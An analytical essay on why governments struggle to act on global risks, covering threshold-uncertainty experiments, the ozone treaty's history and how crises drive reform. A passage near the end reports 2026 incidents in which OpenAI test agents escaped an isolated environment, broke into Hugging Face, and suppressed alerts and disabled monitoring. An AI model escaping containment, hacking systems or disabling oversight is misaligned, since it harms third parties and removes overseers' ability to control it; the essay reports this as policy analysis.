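In the most direct test, countries where more of their own sulphur fell cut their emissions more, but with 26 countries the estimate was only marginally significant. The evidence that a country's own share matters therefore comes mostly from comparing sulphur with nitrogen oxides, which differ in other ways too. A government can order a few power stations to cut sulphur, especially if it owns them, but nitrogen oxides also come from vehicles owned by millions of people. Murdoch and Sandler say that to cut nitrogen oxides, a government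 first has to solve a collective-action problem among its own drivers. Scientists also understood the damage from sulphur better.

Power stations also emitted almost a quarter of the nitrogen oxides. A better test would compare how much countries cut each pollutant from the same stations, because the owners would be the same but the share of the benefit that stayed within the country would differ.

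### Experiments with a known and an unknown threshold

In a laboratory experiment described in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips, which represented cuts in pollution, with the first ten costing €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, a catastrophe cost each student about half of a €31 stake.

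Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, though neither was binding. Ten groups played each of four versions:

| Threshold | Loss per student | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

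Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made no significant difference, but uncertainty about the threshold that would trigger it did. All 20 groups that did not know the threshold failed to avoid the catastrophe. Sixteen bought too few chips to have any chance of escape. The other four had a chance of between 7 and 20 per cent, but all fell short of the threshold picked by a computerised wheel.

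The reason is that uncertainty about the threshold changes how much one more chip is worth. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine students have bought 15 chips each, the tenth student can prevent a €15 loss by spending €6. If the threshold may be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the usual €0.05, the buyer gains €0.20 from an expensive chip that costs €1. The ten students together gain €2 from it, so the group benefits if everyone buys more, but each student would rather someone else did.

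When the students knew the threshold, 98 per cent contributed at least what they had pledged. Those who didn't know it proposed higher targets, about 166 chips on average instead of 150, but most of them then broke their pledges. They told the researchers afterwards that they had made their proposals to motivate the others.

If the threshold lies somewhere in a range *W* chips wide, one more chip is worth 15/*W* + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which exceeds the €1 price only when *W* is less than about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested one range narrower than this and one wider. With a range of 145 to 155, four of the ten groups made certain of avoiding catastrophe, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it. With a range of 140 to 160, every group failed.

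*On the provision of public goods with probabilistic and ambiguous thresholds* reports a different set of experiments, in which cooperation suffered most when players did not know how likely each possible threshold was. That is closer to what governments face with a new technology such as advanced AI, where nobody can list the possible danger points and assign equal odds to each.

### Warnings that arrive halfway through

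A warning might help when a threshold is unknown, but it may have to be precise. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) found that a warning accurate to within 10 per cent of the threshold's true value helped, though not reliably, while one accurate only to within 30 per cent did not help.

In that experiment, the warning confirmed what players already expected. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2026) tested a warning that carried bad news. The experiment placed 750 people recruited online in groups of five. Each person had 40 tokens and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed less than the threshold, everyone lost 90 per cent of what they had left.

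Some groups began with a threshold of between 50 and 150 tokens. After five rounds they learned that it was really between 135 and 165, or, in a more precise version, between 145 and 155. The researchers compared them with groups that had known from the start that they would need about 150:

| Threshold that players knew of | Groups contributing at least 150 |
|---|---|
| 150 throughout | 64% |
| 100 to 200 throughout | 28% |
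| 50 to 150, then 135 to 165 | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 145 to 155 | 36% |

Groups that received warnings responded by contributing much more in the second half than groups that received none. But they did not reach 150 significantly more often than groups that had faced the uncertain high threshold all along. With 25 groups in each version, 28 and 36 per cent differ by only two groups.

Groups that started slowly had little room to catch up, because a group could contribute at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds. One that had contributed 60 by halfway needed 90 more. The precise warning may have helped groups at the lower level, since all of them reached 100 tokens, compared with 80 per cent of groups that received no warning.

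All groups that knew the threshold exactly reached it when it was 100 tokens, but only 64 per cent did when it was 150, so certainty does not guarantee cooperation when the threshold is high. With the lower threshold, uncertainty about its exact value did not significantly reduce contributions, contrary to earlier experiments. Hurlstone and colleagues think this was because their experiment used a narrower range of possible thresholds.

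### From students to states

In one respect, these games are clearer evidence than history, because the players had no factories, old laws or lobbyists and cooperation still collapsed. Free-riding can therefore undermine cooperation even in a group that starts from scratch, so it is a separate obstacle from inertia.

It is much less clear how often free-riding stops states from cooperating. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that nobody knows whether the numbers in their game correspond to anything in real climate policy. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, the widest range of uncertainty about the threshold that still allows cooperation grows in proportion to the loss. If catastrophe cost each student €150 instead of €15, that range would be about 158 chips. A self-interested government that believed the catastrophe would be enormous would therefore have reason to act despite great uncertainty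 about the threshold, provided it expected others to act too. The experiments apply best to dangers that are serious but bearable, and to governments that only half believe in worse ones.

States also differ from the students in the experiments in ways that could help or hurt cooperation. A few states are large enough to gain by acting alone. States also meet repeatedly, can punish one another, and can make payments or restrict trade, which Barrett and Dannenberg recommend when fear of the threshold is too weak. But unlike a student with chips to contribute, a state must first win over its own industries and voters.

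The students were more generous than theory predicted. If they acted only out of self-interest, groups facing an unknown threshold were expected to buy no chips, but many students bought the ten cheap ones and stopped. The closest equivalent among governments would be to adopt low-cost measures and leave the expensive ones to others.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

In a "tragedy of the commons", people overuse a shared resource such as a fishery because each person keeps all of their own catch but bears only part of the loss. The American law professor Jonathan Wiener thinks rare catastrophes present a different problem. Fishing communities can see catches fall and prices rise, and many have agreed on limits in time. In a review of books on catastrophe by Richard Posner and Jared Diamond, Wiener (2005) noted that an engineered plague or an accident in a physics experiment might give no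 gradual signal.

*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) gives three reasons why societies neglect global risks. The first is that people judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall a catastrophe that has never happened. Governments also lack experience of such catastrophes. Leigh contrasts extinction with house fires, which affect about one house in 300 each year, often enough for insurers to set premiums and councils to decide how many firefighters to hire.

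A society cannot learn from an event that ends it. Wiener argues that this, rather than uncertainty, is the best argument for precaution. Doctors may be very unsure about a new medicine, but they can learn by trying it on a few people and stopping if it does harm.

Wiener also blames "mass numbing", in which the victims become a statistic and people care little more about a billion deaths than about a million. His last reason is that the law deters these harms too weakly. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs an experiment with a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company cannot pay more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $100 million to make the experiment safe. If the accident also destroyed the courts, nobody could make the company pay at all. Safety rules and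 charges that apply before an accident avoid this weakness.

Wiener observed in 2005 that the smaller the probability people are willing to consider, the more catastrophes they can imagine, until it is almost impossible to decide which to guard against first. Guarding against one danger can also create another. For example, an attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into many smaller ones that are more likely to hit the Earth.

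### How good is the psychological evidence?

People often exaggerate rare risks as well as neglecting them. Yudkowsky (2008) describes a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues in which people severely overestimated how often rare causes of death occur. Sunstein and Zeckhauser, in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, explain how both errors can come from the same habit, because people take excessive precautions when they can easily recall an example and too few when they cannot. Their explanation fits Wiener's argument fairly well, since newspapers report even rare causes of death, but people have no example of human extinction to recall. It also implies that a vivid film or a minor accident could turn neglect into panic.

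The evidence for numbing is weaker. *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (Arithmetic of Compassion, 2019) describes it as an inability to scale up concern for one person to millions. A famous experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic seemed to show a similar effect, with people giving more than twice as much to a named hungry girl in Mali as to a campaign that described millions of hungry people in statistics. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment in 2023 with about 1,000 people and found essentially no difference.

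That failure counts against one well-known demonstration, but the two claims differ. Someone might treat a named child and a statistic alike and still care far less than a thousand times as much about a thousand children as about one. Even so, it would be unwise to base an explanation of government policy on this effect, especially since officials can multiply deaths by a standard value without feeling anything.

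Leigh offers a simpler explanation that doesn't rely on psychological quirks. Learning about a global danger takes time, and one vote will hardly affect the outcome, so voters can reasonably choose not to bother. Politicians also have no visible result to point to when they prevent a disaster, whereas responding well to one gets them on the news. Even experience may not overcome these incentives. Despite the warnings from SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika, many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment and tests for COVID-19 in early 2020.

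### How scale makes inertia worse

Free-riding and past investment can together block a change that neither would block alone. The old power station from the earlier examples costs 40 to run and 50 to replace, and its smoke causes 15 in damage. If all of the damage falls at home, keeping the station costs the country 55, so the government has good reason to require the replacement. If 50 countries share the damage equally, the government counts only its own share, which is 0.3. Keeping the station then appears to cost 40.3, less than replacing it, so it stays open.

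Yet the same selfish government would have chosen the clean design if the old station had never existed. Lock-in raises the cost of stopping the harm, and free-riding reduces the benefit that a government weighs against that cost.

Each country that must approve a treaty also adds its own veto players. Even willing governments cause delay if everyone has to wait for the slowest. Suppose ratification takes a country two years on average, but the times vary widely, following an exponential distribution. The slowest of 50 countries would then take about nine years on average. A treaty that can start with a smaller group avoids much of this wait, but starting early helps only if safety does not depend on the least protective country.

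Feedback on global risks also comes later. People in a smoky city can see the problem, and a mayor who closes a furnace can see the result within days. Sulphur stays in the air for a week at most, so a grid of monitoring stations could show European governments whose pollution was landing where. Carbon dioxide warms the whole planet for centuries, and no country can trace part of a heatwave to a particular power station. Meanwhile, owners keep building equipment that commits the world to further emissions.

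Responsibility for a global risk may also be unclear. When American agencies disagreed about asbestos, Congress or the president could have settled the matter, but countries have no higher authority to settle their disagreements. Milkoreit (2025), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, argues that climate, biodiversity, oceans and land cannot be managed separately when a change in one may push the others past a tipping point. Engineered diseases raise a similar problem because they concern health ministries, arms-control diplomats, science funders and companies that sell DNA.

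### Neglected local hazards and quick global action

People can neglect local dangers too. Leaded petrol did most of its harm in the cities where people burned it, and asbestos mainly harms people who work or live near it, yet the United States took decades to deal with each. The country would have kept nearly all of the benefit of acting sooner, so free-riding between countries explains almost none of the delay.

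Leigh gives two older examples from Diamond's book *Collapse*. The people of Easter Island cut down their trees faster than the forest could grow back, and the Norse settlers of Greenland kept raising cattle and making hay as the climate cooled, while the nearby Inuit lived well by fishing and hunting. These examples are weaker evidence than they look. Wiener objected in 2005 that Diamond had mostly selected societies that collapsed, which makes it impossible to test what separates them from those that survived. Geneticists who studied the DNA of past Easter Islanders have since found no sign that the population crashed before Europeans arrived.

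Global action can also be quick. The ozone treaty is the best-known example, but eradicating smallpox was harder in one respect. It was a pure weakest-link problem, because a single remaining outbreak could have spread the disease again. The World Health Organization began an intensified campaign in 1967, when smallpox was still infecting more than 10 million people a year, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million, roughly a third of it from international donors, and both the United States and the Soviet Union supported it during the Cold War.

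Smallpox was global, but it lacked most of the features that make global risks hard to act on. Each country protected its own people by vaccinating them, so it kept much of the benefit. Health workers could see within weeks whether an outbreak had stopped. Rich countries could save money by ending their own vaccination programmes once the disease was gone everywhere, which gave them a selfish reason to pay for the last campaigns in poor countries. And no industry had billions invested in a business that depended on the virus.

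## How the ozone treaty and past crises changed entrenched practice

Unlike smallpox, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had an industry behind them. Thomas Midgley, the engineer who had put lead into petrol, helped to develop them around 1928 as a refrigerant that neither burned nor poisoned people. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, insulating foam and air conditioners, and to clean electronic parts. By the mid-1980s, American equipment worth about $135 billion depended on CFCs, according to the industry. Yet governments agreed in 1987 to halve production, and rich countries had almost stopped making CFCs by 1996.

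### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift upwards until ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to another oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

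The mechanism by which CFCs could damage ozone was newly discovered, and Parson associates such new mechanisms of harm with delay. Manufacturers pointed out that nobody had observed any loss of ozone. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. The promise required little of the company at the time, but senators later held DuPont to it.

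Spray cans, which used more than half of all CFCs, changed quickly because another gas or a hand pump could do the same job. Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays before the United States banned most of them in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, while the European Community settled for a 30 per cent cut. World production fell for several years, but growth in cooling, foam and solvents brought it back near its old peak by the mid-1980s.

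Further limits were much harder to win. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 16 per cent of the ozone would eventually be lost. It lowered the estimate to 5–9 per cent in 1982 and 2–4 per cent in 1984, so waiting seemed more reasonable each time. In 1980 the EPA suggested capping all CFC production. Manufacturers and their customers formed an alliance to oppose the idea, and the Reagan administration dropped it. DuPont then wound down its research on substitutes, because nobody would pay several times as much for a replacement while CFCs remained legal.

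Inertia only partly explains this delay. Anyone designing a spray can from scratch in 1975 could have left out CFCs, but refrigerator makers had no safe alternative on the market, partly because no rule gave chemical companies a reason to develop one.

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on ozone research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted such a hole in the ozone layer, and scientists disagreed about its cause.

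The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, used a lawsuit to make the EPA decide by 1987 whether to regulate CFCs. American manufacturers now faced national limits that their foreign competitors might escape. In September 1986 their alliance endorsed international limits on the growth of CFCs, and DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

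On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Its members have tightened it many times since:

| Meeting | Main change |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Rich countries to halve CFCs by 1999 |
| London, 1990 | Rich countries to end CFCs by 2000; a fund for poorer countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Rich countries to end CFCs by 1996; first limits on HCFCs, a milder substitute |
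| Montreal, 2007 | End of HCFCs brought forward by about ten years |
| Kigali, 2016 | Large cuts in HFCs, a substitute that spares ozone but warms the climate |

DuPont did not fully reverse its position until after the 1987 signing. Three senators had reminded its chairman, Richard Heckert, of the company's 1975 promise, and on 4 March 1988 he replied that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere, and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

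### What loosened the lock-in

DuPont could stop making CFCs and keep its customers by selling them HCFCs and HFCs instead. Many customers turned out to need neither. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water or a solvent made from citrus peel, and some redesigned their processes to eliminate cleaning. The protocol also limited the production of new CFCs rather than the use of old machines. Households could keep their refrigerators until they wore out, so the change stranded relatively little equipment.

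Governments could track the output of a small number of chemical plants, whereas cutting nitrogen oxides meant dealing with millions of drivers.

Trade rules gave countries a reason to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later also products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Suppose that staying out saves a country 10, while losing trade with each member costs it 0.5. Staying out then brings a net gain of 5 when there are 10 members, breaks even at 20, and brings a net loss of 10 at 40. Each new member makes joining more worthwhile, so membership has increasing returns, like the technologies in Arthur's model. Negotiators also ensured that the first countries to ratify would not be bound alone, because the protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's CFC use had ratified it.

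Poorer countries used few CFCs in 1987 but expected to buy many more refrigerators. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, which did not satisfy China or India. In 1990 members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays poorer countries' extra costs of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the fund for 2027–29. Of this, $360 million was new money and the rest was left over from earlier years.

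Members can tighten the limits on a chemical the Montreal Protocol already covers without asking each legislature to ratify the change. A two-thirds vote is enough if it includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries, though in practice members have reached consensus. The change binds all members about six months after notification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that countries must ratify.

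The ozone treaty's expert panels, which included engineers from companies that used CFCs, helped members adjust its limits. The limits created a market for substitutes, the engineers reported which uses no longer needed CFCs, and members tightened the limits again. Policy feedback had protected leaded petrol for decades, but here it worked against CFCs.

### Production and recovery

The treaty's members have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to its secretariat. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly, because some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for about a century. The 2022 assessment sponsored by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole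 confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full report of the next assessment is expected at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

A single year's hole is a poor guide to this trend. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was among the five or so weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest by area in 48 years, because unusual weather kept the air over Antarctica cold and enclosed. The atmospheric scientist Paul Newman estimates that it could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been as abundant in the air as in 2000 (quoted in NOAA, 2026).

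In 2009, Newman and colleagues simulated a world without the ozone treaty. They found that if CFC production had kept growing by 3 per cent a year, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. The result depends on the assumed growth rate, but governments could justify the cost of acting without expecting a loss nearly that large.

The protocol has also suffered from policy drift. It exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock, or raw material for other products, because negotiators expected factories to consume nearly all of it. Scientists had assumed that about 0.5 per cent of feedstock production leaked, but Reimann (2026) puts the usual figure at 3.6 per cent. If leaks continue at this rate, they could delay ozone recovery in the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years. Eos' *Repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected* explains that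 some of the feedstock goes into the gases that replaced CFCs. The treaty's measure of production excludes feedstocks, so the 99.5 per cent figure does not reflect these leaks.

Atmospheric monitoring has sometimes revealed emissions missing from official figures. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which should have been falling steadily, had risen since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions dropped after the discovery. The atmosphere now also contains more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, than official reports can explain. At their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's members asked for more analysis but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

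### Why governments agreed

Nobody would have restricted CFCs without the 1974 hypothesis, but scientific evidence does not explain the timing very well. The forecasts of 1984 were milder than those of 1979, and negotiators signed the protocol before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole. In his 2003 book *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, Parson gives the hole less credit than a 1986 international scientific assessment that made the basic facts much harder for delegations to dispute. The hole probably still made voters and ministers more anxious. Evidence had a clearer effect in 1988, when DuPont reversed its position nine days after the panel's report.

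The United States also had a strong self-interest in the treaty. The EPA estimated that the 1987 protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century. If the country had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion, more than 60 times the cost, so free-riding by other countries should hardly have mattered.

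These numbers may explain why America led, but other rich countries also had much to gain, and Britain and France still resisted deep cuts until late in the negotiations. Murdoch and Sandler found that by 1989 many countries had already cut CFCs by more than the protocol then required. They took this as a sign that the treaty at first mostly formalized cuts governments were willing to make anyway. Their finding tells us less about the later phase-out, which required far more of many more countries.

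DuPont's behaviour does not fit the suspicion of some European officials that it already had a substitute and wanted the law to create customers for it. The company had cut back its research around 1981, and it was still defending CFCs in March 1988. A weaker commercial motive is more plausible. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales, and the company was better placed than most rivals to develop expensive replacements, so once regulation looked likely, it had little to lose and perhaps something to gain. This helps to explain why the industry gave way, but not why governments had begun to press it.

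The trade rules and the fund cannot have caused the American decision to seek a treaty, because they came out of the later negotiations. They explain much better why every country eventually joined. South Korea, for example, exported refrigerators and air-conditioned cars to members, and it joined in 1992. No single cause explains the whole course of events, and the case that treaty design mattered is strongest for the period after 1987.

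### What fossil fuels lack

Old refrigerators kept running after CFC production ended because a small charge of refrigerant can last for a refrigerator's whole life. Gas-fired power stations need a constant supply of fuel, so ending natural gas production would strand them at once. The World Resources Institute's *Breaking Carbon Lock-In through Innovation and Decline* gives the example of Ontario, where companies have built more than 9,000 megawatts of gas-fired capacity since 2006, about a third of the province's total. Much of it should last for 30 years.

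DuPont could make the replacement for its own CFCs, but a coal company cannot use its mines to make solar panels. Fossil fuels also provide a large part of some governments' revenue, and far more companies and countries produce them than produced CFCs. A trade ban would be harder to design because almost every product takes fossil energy to make. No major country can expect to gain 60 times its costs by giving up fossil fuels on its own.

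HFCs are a useful comparison because they harm the climate like carbon dioxide but come from an industry much like the one that made CFCs. When members agreed in Kigali to cut them, consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) explains that substitutes existed for many uses, so limits on production suited HFCs better than the climate treaties' limits on emissions. By October 2026, 175 of the protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment, and world production had peaked in 2023.

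The secretariat expects the amendment to prevent emissions equal to more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050. This is a large amount for one group of chemicals, but only about an eighth of the 660 billion tonnes to which existing fossil-fuel infrastructure had committed the world. The negotiations took seven years even under these favourable conditions.

Governments can create some of the missing conditions. Germany paid for early solar research and then guaranteed prices for solar power, which produced manufacturers, installers and customers who defended the policy. But the World Resources Institute essay also describes how energy companies and grid operators in Germany and Britain slowed the growth of renewable power and secured new market rules that favoured their own plants. It concludes that governments need to wind down the old technology as well as support the new one.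 The Montreal Protocol did both, because its limits on CFCs also made substitutes worth selling.

### When a crisis creates an opening

The American political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and officials learn about at nearly the same time. The Antarctic ozone hole only partly fits this definition, because it developed over years, but it had a similar effect on attention. It also became public just after governments had signed a convention under which they could negotiate limits.

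The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that a problem leads to new policy when there is a workable proposal and favourable politics at the same time, and that such opportunities are brief. If public attention to a disaster halved every six months, a government that took two years to draft a law would finish with one-sixteenth of the attention left, while one that could adapt an existing draft in six months would still have half.

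The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill shows why it helps to have a policy drafted before a crisis. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s without passing a comprehensive law. When the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, legislators still had disputes to settle, but they did not have to devise a policy from scratch, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990.

Someone must also have the authority to act on the proposal. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping affected countries. They negotiated at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in the previous two years. The conventions were modest, though, and did not include requirements for safer reactor design.

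### Three crises and what outlasted them

Wilkinson and colleagues, who expect that rapid progress on governing AI may have to wait for a crisis, examined three earlier ones for the Chatham House report. The reforms that followed lasted to very different degrees:

| Crisis | What lasted | What faded or never came |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | New international oversight, stronger capital rules, extra supervision of the largest banks | Emergency support, and part of the new American supervision |
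| WannaCry, 2017 | A more centralised British response to cyberattacks | International rules |
| COVID-19 | Some changes to international health law | Most of the coordination that the pandemic had required |

In the 2008 financial crisis, the American market for risky mortgages collapsed, and the losses spread through banks around the world. Central banks and finance ministries already had staff, data and emergency powers, so they could act within days. They later turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which still monitors the world's financial system. The Basel III agreement required banks to hold more capital against losses, and regulators now supervise the largest banks more closely once they pass set thresholds.

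Even these reforms have weakened in places. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied stricter American supervision to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, but in 2018 Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in 2023, and experts disagree about whether the old rules would have saved it. Durable reforms can also be unfair, as many poorer countries hurt by the original crisis had little influence over the new system.

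WannaCry was malicious software that attackers used to lock people's files and demand payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, through a flaw that Microsoft had already released an update to fix. It disrupted more than a third of the trusts that run hospitals and other health services in England, and cost the National Health Service £92 million. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, then less than a year old, coordinated the official response, and the government later gave central authorities more responsibility for dealing with such attacks.

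Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the lack of international reform to the absence of any institution with jurisdiction, but rivalry between governments explains it at least as well. The attackers, whom several governments linked to North Korea, used a technique that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Governments that develop such techniques would have reason to resist strict limits on them even if a suitable institution existed.

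COVID-19 did far more damage, with estimates of total excess deaths ranging from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. But governments disputed its origin, competed for vaccines and followed very different policies. The World Health Organization could declare an emergency but could not make countries cooperate. The pandemic agreement its members adopted in 2025 leaves important commitments on vaccines and money vague or non-binding.

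It is slightly too harsh to say that COVID-19 produced almost no durable international system. Countries also amended the International Health Regulations, which already bound them, to create a higher level of alert for pandemics. The changes took effect in September 2025, though the United States rejected them. This fits the broader finding that crises more often strengthen existing arrangements than create new ones.

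Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the financial reforms to four conditions: the crisis hurt all the major economies, experts understood its causes, capable institutions already existed, and a few officials had the authority to act quickly. Three cases are too few to tell which condition mattered most, since the financial crisis had all four and COVID-19 lacked several at once.

### Official responses to the AI incidents of 2026

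In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

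Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He is relying on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so he did not have to wait for a new law on AI. He wants the court to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total only $400,000. If it counted every person OpenAI had misled, the penalties could be enormous. Either way, the court orders may matter more than the penalties.

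The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the suit singled it out for a problem facing "every major AI lab". That may be true, but it is a weak defence against the separate claim that the company misled the public about its own safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on either allegation.

OpenAI responded before the state did. By late August it said it was isolating its tests more thoroughly, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. Its spokesman told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the company had also published technical and independent reports and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.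 This could mean that the new safeguards were inadequate, or that closer scrutiny had exposed an older weakness.

OpenAI could make these changes quickly because it needed nobody's permission, but it could also reverse them if they became expensive. A court order would be slower to obtain and harder to abandon. Neither would automatically bind other developers, though they would learn from a ruling against OpenAI that existing law covers this kind of testing.

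The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine companies that break the rules. In the United States, none of the federal AI safety bills discussed earlier had become law by early December.

That is weak evidence that the incidents will lead to nothing. Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and 22 months to pass the Dodd-Frank Act after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Legislators have several AI bills to work from but have not agreed on who should be responsible. Some of the bills would give the Commerce Department much more control over private evaluators than others would.

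The limited damage may make a strong response less likely. Hugging Face said that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, which is serious for a security team but hardly noticeable to most voters. Wilkinson and colleagues found that crises produce less cooperation when people can blame particular actors, so the dispute over whether to blame one company or the whole industry could also weaken the response. On the other hand, the incident falls within cybersecurity, where agencies and technical experts with authority already exist, as they did during WannaCry.

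### Crises that changed nothing

Most accounts of how crises lead to reform start from a famous reform and work backwards. Suppose 100 crises occur and 20 lead to reform. If researchers study 18 of those 20 but only 8 of the other 80, reform will appear to follow 69 per cent of crises instead of 20 per cent.

The same bias can make preparation look more useful than it is. If 12 of the 20 successful cases and 48 of the 80 failures had a proposal ready, the rate was 60 per cent in both groups, and preparation made no visible difference. A historian who looked only at the successes might still credit the proposals. Wilkinson and colleagues partly avoid this mistake by including COVID-19, but they chose their cases to show different kinds of response, not to measure how often reform follows a crisis.

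Some dangerous accidents leave little trace in policy because few people learn what happened. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and members of the Biological Weapons Convention did not create an inspection system. A history of focusing events would probably omit Sverdlovsk, because an accident can hardly draw attention to a risk when a government conceals its cause.

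The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg had a better test of the effect of attention. They gathered data on about 5,000 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002, whether or not anyone had responded, and checked which ones led the United States to send relief. A disaster was less likely to receive relief if it happened during the Olympic Games, when news programmes had less time for it. The Games do not affect how deadly a disaster is, so attention itself seems to affect what governments do. However, sending relief is much easier than passing a regulation that an industry opposes, so attention alone may do less to bring about regulation.

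## Rules and technologies that can be corrected later

Many crises change nothing, so they are an unreliable way to correct a technology. Collingridge wanted societies to choose technologies they could correct cheaply without a crisis. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he assumed that people would always make mistakes, so he cared mainly about how quickly they could discover a mistake and what it would cost to undo.

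### Collingridge's remedies

One of Collingridge's remedies was to keep alternatives available, so that a society never depends on a single technology. The United States did the opposite in the late 1960s, when it put its reactor research money into one breeder design.

He also preferred small units that people can build quickly. Suppose a region expects to need 1,000 megawatts of extra electricity in ten years. One large power station would cost 1,000 and take ten years to build, while ten small ones would cost 120 each and take two years each. If the forecast is right, the small stations cost 200 more in total. If the region turns out to need only half as much, it can stop after five and spend 400 less than on the large station. The small stations are cheaper on average if the chance of this lower demand is more than one in three.

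Collingridge studied system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. As Genus and Stirling explain, he found that long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure can make a technology cheaper to run but much more expensive to correct.

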